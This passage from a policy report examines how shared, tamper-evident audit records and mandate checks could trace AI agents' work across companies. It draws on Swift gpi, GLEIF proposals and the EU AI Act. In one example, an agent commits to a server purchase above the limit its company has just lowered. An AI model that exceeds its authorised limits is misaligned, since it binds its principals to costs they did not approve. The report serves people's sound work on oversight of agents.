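If each company kept its own log, the hotel chain would be roughly where banks were before gpi. The broker would have to pass a question about late chairs to B, which would pass it to the subcontractor. A trace identifier would help each of them find the right record quickly, but somebody would still have to ask. That is acceptable for an investigation after the event, when sound evidence matters more than a few days' delay, but it is a poor way to find a job that is stuck now.

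A live record would be harder to build for agents than it was for payments. Swift already carried the payment messages, but no company carries all the messages between AI agents, so a shared tracker would have to rely on operators' own reports for almost every step. Many banks neglected such reports until Swift made them compulsory.

Access would also be harder to arrange. In gpi, the banks at both ends can see the whole chain. The order for chairs has one beginning and several ends, and some of the companies at those ends compete with each other. Supplier A should not see B's price. The broker may not want the hotel chain to see B at all, because the hotel chain could then order from B directly next time.

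A mixed design could avoid some of these problems. The shared record would hold only the trace identifier, the step and parent codes, a status and a hash of the full entry, while each operator would keep its own full entries. *AOS* similarly passes along short codes that point to protected records. The hotel chain could see that an unnamed subcontractor was late with the painting. If the paint turned out to contain lead, the chain could ask for the full entries and check them against the hashes. The broker could still delete its own log, but as long as it had reported its requests to suppliers at the time, it could no longer hide how many it had asked.

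Neither ATI nor Agent Flight Recorder tests an arrangement like this. Even with every name hidden, the arrangement would expose some business secrets, because a run of new steps under one trace identifier can reveal that a deal is close.

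## Who could make the operators of AI agents share such a record?

The hotel chain's broker has good reason not to report which suppliers it asked or what it told them. Many banks were slow to report too, and Swift got them to do it partly because it could reject their messages and show their ratings to other banks. A shared record for AI agents would need somebody with similar leverage over the operators.

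### One governor, common rules or none

That leverage depends on what the companies have agreed beforehand. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, which the Gradient Institute wrote for the Australian government in August 2026, distinguishes three settings:

- One organisation governs every agent. An insurer, for example, can order all its teams to log their agents' work in one place.
- Several organisations accept common rules, which they write together or which a go-between such as a marketplace lays down. Each still controls only its own agents.
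- No one governs. Agents deal with strangers on the open internet, and companies adopt shared standards only if they want to.

gpi is a case of common rules, with Swift as the go-between that keeps the record.

A single job can span several settings. The hotel chain may have a contract with the broker that covers their agents, while the broker's agent finds Supplier B on the open internet. A company can also deal with outside agents without noticing. If it sets up an agent to run a help desk for human customers and a customer sends an agent instead, the help desk agent is talking to one the company doesn't govern.

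When the chairs arrived with lead paint, the hotel chain couldn't join its own records to the subcontractor's. The Gradient Institute calls this a "broken attribution chain". It recommends that companies with common rules set up three things:

- A shared identity system, so that anyone can check which company or person answers for an agent.
- A shared log that the companies can trust, because they could tell if somebody had altered it.
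- Signed records. Each company signs the entries about its own agents. A signature doesn't prove that an entry is true, but it commits the company to what it wrote.

With all three, the hotel chain could show what each company had recorded about the paint. In gpi, members rely on Swift for both the identities and the log.

Even with good records, a company can't reverse a purchase alone once its agent has committed to it. It has to persuade the seller, start a dispute or go to court. In one of the institute's examples, a company authorises its agent to spend up to $20,000 on servers, then realises during the negotiations that it meant $10,000 and lowers the limit. The agent checked its authority only at the start, so it agrees to a price above the new limit. The buyer's practical recourse is the marketplace's dispute process.

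The agent could have prevented this by checking its limit again before committing. The marketplace could also require both agents to restate the terms first, or give each company time to cancel afterwards. Swift can sometimes block a payment that is still on its way, but an order can bind both companies as soon as the seller's agent accepts. Common rules for agents would therefore have to add a pause, which would make ordering somewhat slower.

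### Five conditions behind gpi

Swift introduced gpi in unusually favourable conditions. AI agents meet few of them in full.

| Condition | Banks on gpi | AI agents | Does it hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised members | Only supervised financial institutions can join | Anyone can run an agent | Only in regulated industries |
| One dominant network that can reject messages | Swift returns payment messages without a UETR | Agents can use the open internet | No, except inside a marketplace or payment network |
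| A narrow, standard transaction | A sum of money goes to an account | Jobs vary and can change on the way | For payments and some routine orders |
| Customers who demand status reports | Company treasurers could switch banks | Large buyers can press their direct suppliers | In part |
| Repeated dealings | Banks use the same correspondents again and again | Some agents meet only once | Among regular trading partners |

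It makes more sense to hold operators responsible, because supervising the agents themselves would be hopeless. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, security researchers traced more than 1.5 million agents to only about 17,000 people. A customer can sue the hotel chain or the furniture makers, even if no authority checks how these companies run their agents.

A common message format would help companies less than it helped banks, because companies can disagree about the meaning of other terms besides "done". The "deadline" for the chairs, for example, could be the day they leave the factory or the day they reach the hotel. The Gradient Institute therefore wants companies to define such terms in their common rules.

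Customer demand also has less effect on operators that the customer doesn't hire directly. The hotel chain can refuse to use a broker that doesn't report, but it has no contract with the subcontractor.

Repeated dealings encourage honesty because a company that cheats may lose future business. An agent can avoid that loss by returning under a new identity, or create several identities that vouch for one another. If every agent's identity can be traced to a company, the company's reputation is at stake. A furniture maker with regular customers then has a reason to behave honestly, though a fraudster could still set up a new company.

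Agents' jobs can also involve more participants than a typical payment. Six companies took part in the order for chairs, including the two suppliers that didn't get the work. If 78% of companies reported to the shared record, and each decided independently, the chance of a complete record would be 0.78^6, or about 23%. If 95% reported, it would be 74%. The true figures could be higher, because companies don't join at random and those that report may prefer to deal with each other. But a voluntary scheme would probably leave more gaps than gpi did with its early members.

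### What could each candidate refuse?

Payment networks come closest to having Swift's power to reject messages. In January 2026, Mastercard introduced a service in Australia that lets some cardholders authorise an AI agent to buy things for them. The shop, its bank and the cardholder's bank can each tell that an agent made the purchase. Visa has processed live payments by agents since December 2025, according to GLEIF's *Agentic AI in Payments* (2026). Either network could refuse an agent's payment that had no trace identifier, though an agent that posed as a human customer would be harder to catch.

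In the order for chairs, a network that handled every payment would record the hotel chain paying the broker, the broker paying B, and B paying the subcontractor. It would have no record of what the orders said about paint, or of Suppliers A and C, because nobody paid them. It might not record anything until the invoices fell due, weeks after the work. The companies could also avoid the network by paying some other way.

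GLEIF's working paper, which does not represent its official position, proposes that payment providers check an agent's mandate as well. The digital version of GLEIF's company identifier already lets a company prove which people may act for it. The proposal would extend this to agents:

1. A company's finance chief has a digital credential that is linked to the company's identifier. The finance chief issues a mandate that lets an agent exchange currencies, up to a certain amount and until a certain date.
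2. The agent sends the mandate and the credentials behind it to the payment provider with its instruction.
3. The provider checks that they lead back to the company, that the company hasn't withdrawn the mandate, and that the payment is within its limits.
4. The provider makes the payment without giving the agent the account's login details. The agent's action goes into a signed log.

This would help establish who authorised a payment, which a trace identifier can't do. It also avoids having to define what counts as the same agent after its operator changes its model or tools. The paper leaves open whether an agent could pass part of its mandate to another, as a chain of agents requires. Payment providers would also need a common way to check mandates. By the paper's own account, the model can't scale without one. GLEIF has an interest in the outcome, since the proposal would give its identifiers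 a new use.

Someone would also have to check things that change after the company issues the mandate, such as sanctions lists or how much of the limit the agent has used. GLEIF considers five candidates for this job. The buyer's bank is regulated and already makes similar checks, but banks have been slow to build services for agents. A payment network could run the checks quickly but would concentrate trust in one company. A neutral identity network doesn't yet exist at the necessary scale. A start-up could move fast but would duplicate others' work. The buyer could run its own checks and keep its data private, but most small firms couldn't manage this.

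GLEIF expects different uses to need different operators. That may suit payments, but it would split the record among them, because each operator would see only the transactions it checked.

A marketplace can see more of each deal, as long as the deal takes place there. It sets the terms for taking part, so it could require operators to report and suspend the agents of those who don't. If the broker and the three suppliers all used one marketplace, it would see every request for a quote, but it wouldn't see B hire the subcontractor by other means. Suppliers might also be wary of a marketplace that sells its own goods, because it could use their records to compete with them.

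Cloud platforms could refuse to run an agent that had no verified operator or kept no log. But they would see little of agents that ran elsewhere, and the Gradient Institute notes that a commercial platform has no incentive to issue identities to agents it doesn't control. If Microsoft, Amazon and Google adopted different standards, companies might struggle to link records across platforms.

Guidance that came out of an international AI safety meeting in Singapore in May 2026 makes whoever operates the orchestration layer responsible for keeping audit trails coherent across organisations. This layer is the software that hands out work to several agents and coordinates them. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed to the wider project, including staff of AI companies and government institutes. The rule is sensible if one company or marketplace runs the whole layer. But in the order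 for chairs, the broker's software coordinates the suppliers, B's software coordinates the painting, and no one's software coordinates both. The rule would also put the broker in charge of the evidence about its own conduct.

Standards bodies such as W3C can only give companies a common format to adopt. They don't carry the traffic, so they can't see it or block it. The Gradient Institute points to Let's Encrypt as a model for agents' identities. Let's Encrypt issues the certificates websites need for encrypted connections, and it became almost universal because it was free and automatic. No comparable issuer exists for agents, and the institute doubts that any single party has the authority or the funding to create one.

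Regulators can fine companies and ban products, but only within their own territory, and they tend to see records only when they ask for them. In 2026, China's internet regulator called for a central platform where people could look up an agent's developer, capabilities and certification. Such a register could help the hotel chain choose an agent, but it wouldn't show where the chairs were.

No candidate could do for agents everything that Swift does for payments. A large buyer or a marketplace is probably best placed to start, because it can make reporting a condition of doing business and has a practical use for the information. If it used an open standard and identified companies by codes that others recognise, a payment network could later refuse any agent's payment that lacked the trace identifier. A regulator could then extend the duty to companies that still had not joined. Swift gpi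 also started with volunteers, but Swift already carried the messages of the banks that had not joined.

### What the law requires of agents' logs

The EU's AI Act has some of the most explicit rules on logging, but they don't create a shared record. Providers of high-risk AI systems must design them to record events automatically. Article 19, reproduced in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, requires providers to keep those logs for at least six months. The European Commission's *Article 26* sets the same duty for organisations that use the systems.

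In both cases the duty covers only logs under the organisation's own control. If the Act applied to the order for chairs, the hotel chain and the broker would each have to keep their own logs. Neither article would require the hotel chain to obtain the broker's logs, or require the two companies to use the same trace identifier.

The Act's logging rules probably wouldn't apply to this order anyway, because buying furniture isn't normally a high-risk use. High-risk uses include employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, according to the National Law Review. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the duties for these uses from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) says that the duties for AI in products such as medical devices start on 2 August 2028, and that the Act does not specify a log of an agent's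 session.

When the duties do apply, companies could comply and still be unable to explain what happened. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026) points out that when several agents contribute to a decision, no single log contains all of it. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) argues that a bare log may satisfy part of the recording duty without supporting the human oversight that the Act separately requires. Suppose a lender's log shows that an agent rejected an application at 14:02 but doesn't identify the credit report that another company's agent supplied. A supervisor then can't tell whether the rejection was justified.

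People who run agents on their own computers are another difficult case. *Right to History* (2026) observes that the Act's logging rule assumes a central provider who controls the log, while these users are provider, deployer and overseer at once. It proposes giving users a right to a complete, tamper-evident record of what an agent did on their machine. That might help a customer in a dispute with a shop, but the shop would still have only its own records.

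The problem extends beyond Europe. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* reviews the EU's rules alongside American and Singaporean guidance, and finds that their audit models assume one application and one transaction. When a job passes through several companies, somebody needs to be able to combine the companies' logs, even though their clocks and formats differ.

The July amendment did give the EU's AI Office strong powers to obtain records after the event. According to the text on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database, the office supervises many systems whose developer also made the underlying AI model, and systems built into very large online platforms and search engines. It can demand information, enter business premises and copy records. These powers might help it reconstruct a serious failure, but they don't let a customer track an order. They also don't cover most companies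 that only use such a system, and other authorities supervise those companies.

For ordinary trade, contracts can fill some of the gap sooner. A standard for AI systems from the security organisation OWASP calls for logs of security-critical actions, including who approved them, when, and with what result. The hotel chain could require its broker to keep these logs with a shared trace identifier, and to require the same of suppliers. It would still have to check whether they complied.

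### Is a shared record worth the risks?

Checking mandates costs more as chains get longer and agents make more transactions. A payment provider could save money by reusing the result of an earlier check, but it might then miss a withdrawn mandate. If an agent makes one payment a second and the provider checks its mandate every ten minutes, up to 600 payments could go through after the company withdraws the mandate. GLEIF's working paper leaves open how old a check may be and who should bear the loss.

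A shared record could limit the cost by covering only steps that commit a company to something, such as orders and payments. The record would then leave out the quotes, which the hotel chain might need to show that the broker favoured one supplier. Small firms would also need a cheap way to report. Entering reports by hand, as some small banks do, wouldn't work for a firm whose agents place thousands of orders a day.

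The objection about trade secrets is harder to answer. Payment records can reveal a company's suppliers, prices and plans. For example, if a bank's agent buys credit reports on several companies in the same industry, an observer could guess where the bank intends to lend. Agents' logs can contain far more than payment records, and *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) warns that a log may contain the data it is supposed to protect.

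Cryptography can help with some of this. An agent can prove that its spending limit covers an order without revealing the limit, so the seller can't raise the price to match. But even if operators report only proofs and hashes, the pattern of entries can reveal a plan, so a shared record would need strict limits on who could see the entries.

The risk of surveillance is a reason to keep as little data as possible in one place. The US Treasury's demands for Swift's messages showed how useful a central collection is to a government. One payment service in GLEIF's paper, zERC20, plans to give investigators a key to a single account when they make a valid legal request. Other accounts would stay private, but the holder of that account would have no say in the disclosure. This is better than handing over the whole database, provided the operator refuses invalid requests and courts don't approve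 overly broad ones. Deleting records early is safer, but it would destroy evidence a customer might need in a dispute.

The power to reject messages is the most useful feature to copy from Swift, but also the most dangerous. A payment network could use missing identifiers as a pretext for shutting out a competitor's agents, and a company that lost access might have no alternative. GLEIF raises a related concern about stablecoins. Visa, Mastercard and Stripe were reported in June 2026 to be working on a joint stablecoin platform, which could make systems more compatible but concentrate control.

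Companies could reduce this risk by separating the roles. One body could issue identities, another could keep the record, and payment networks could refuse transactions only under published rules with a right of appeal. A committee of public authorities from more than 50 jurisdictions already oversees GLEIF's identifier system. Separate bodies would be slower than Swift to agree on changes. The users could instead own the record keeper, as banks own Swift. But if votes followed usage, as they do at Swift, the largest operators would have the most say over the rules.
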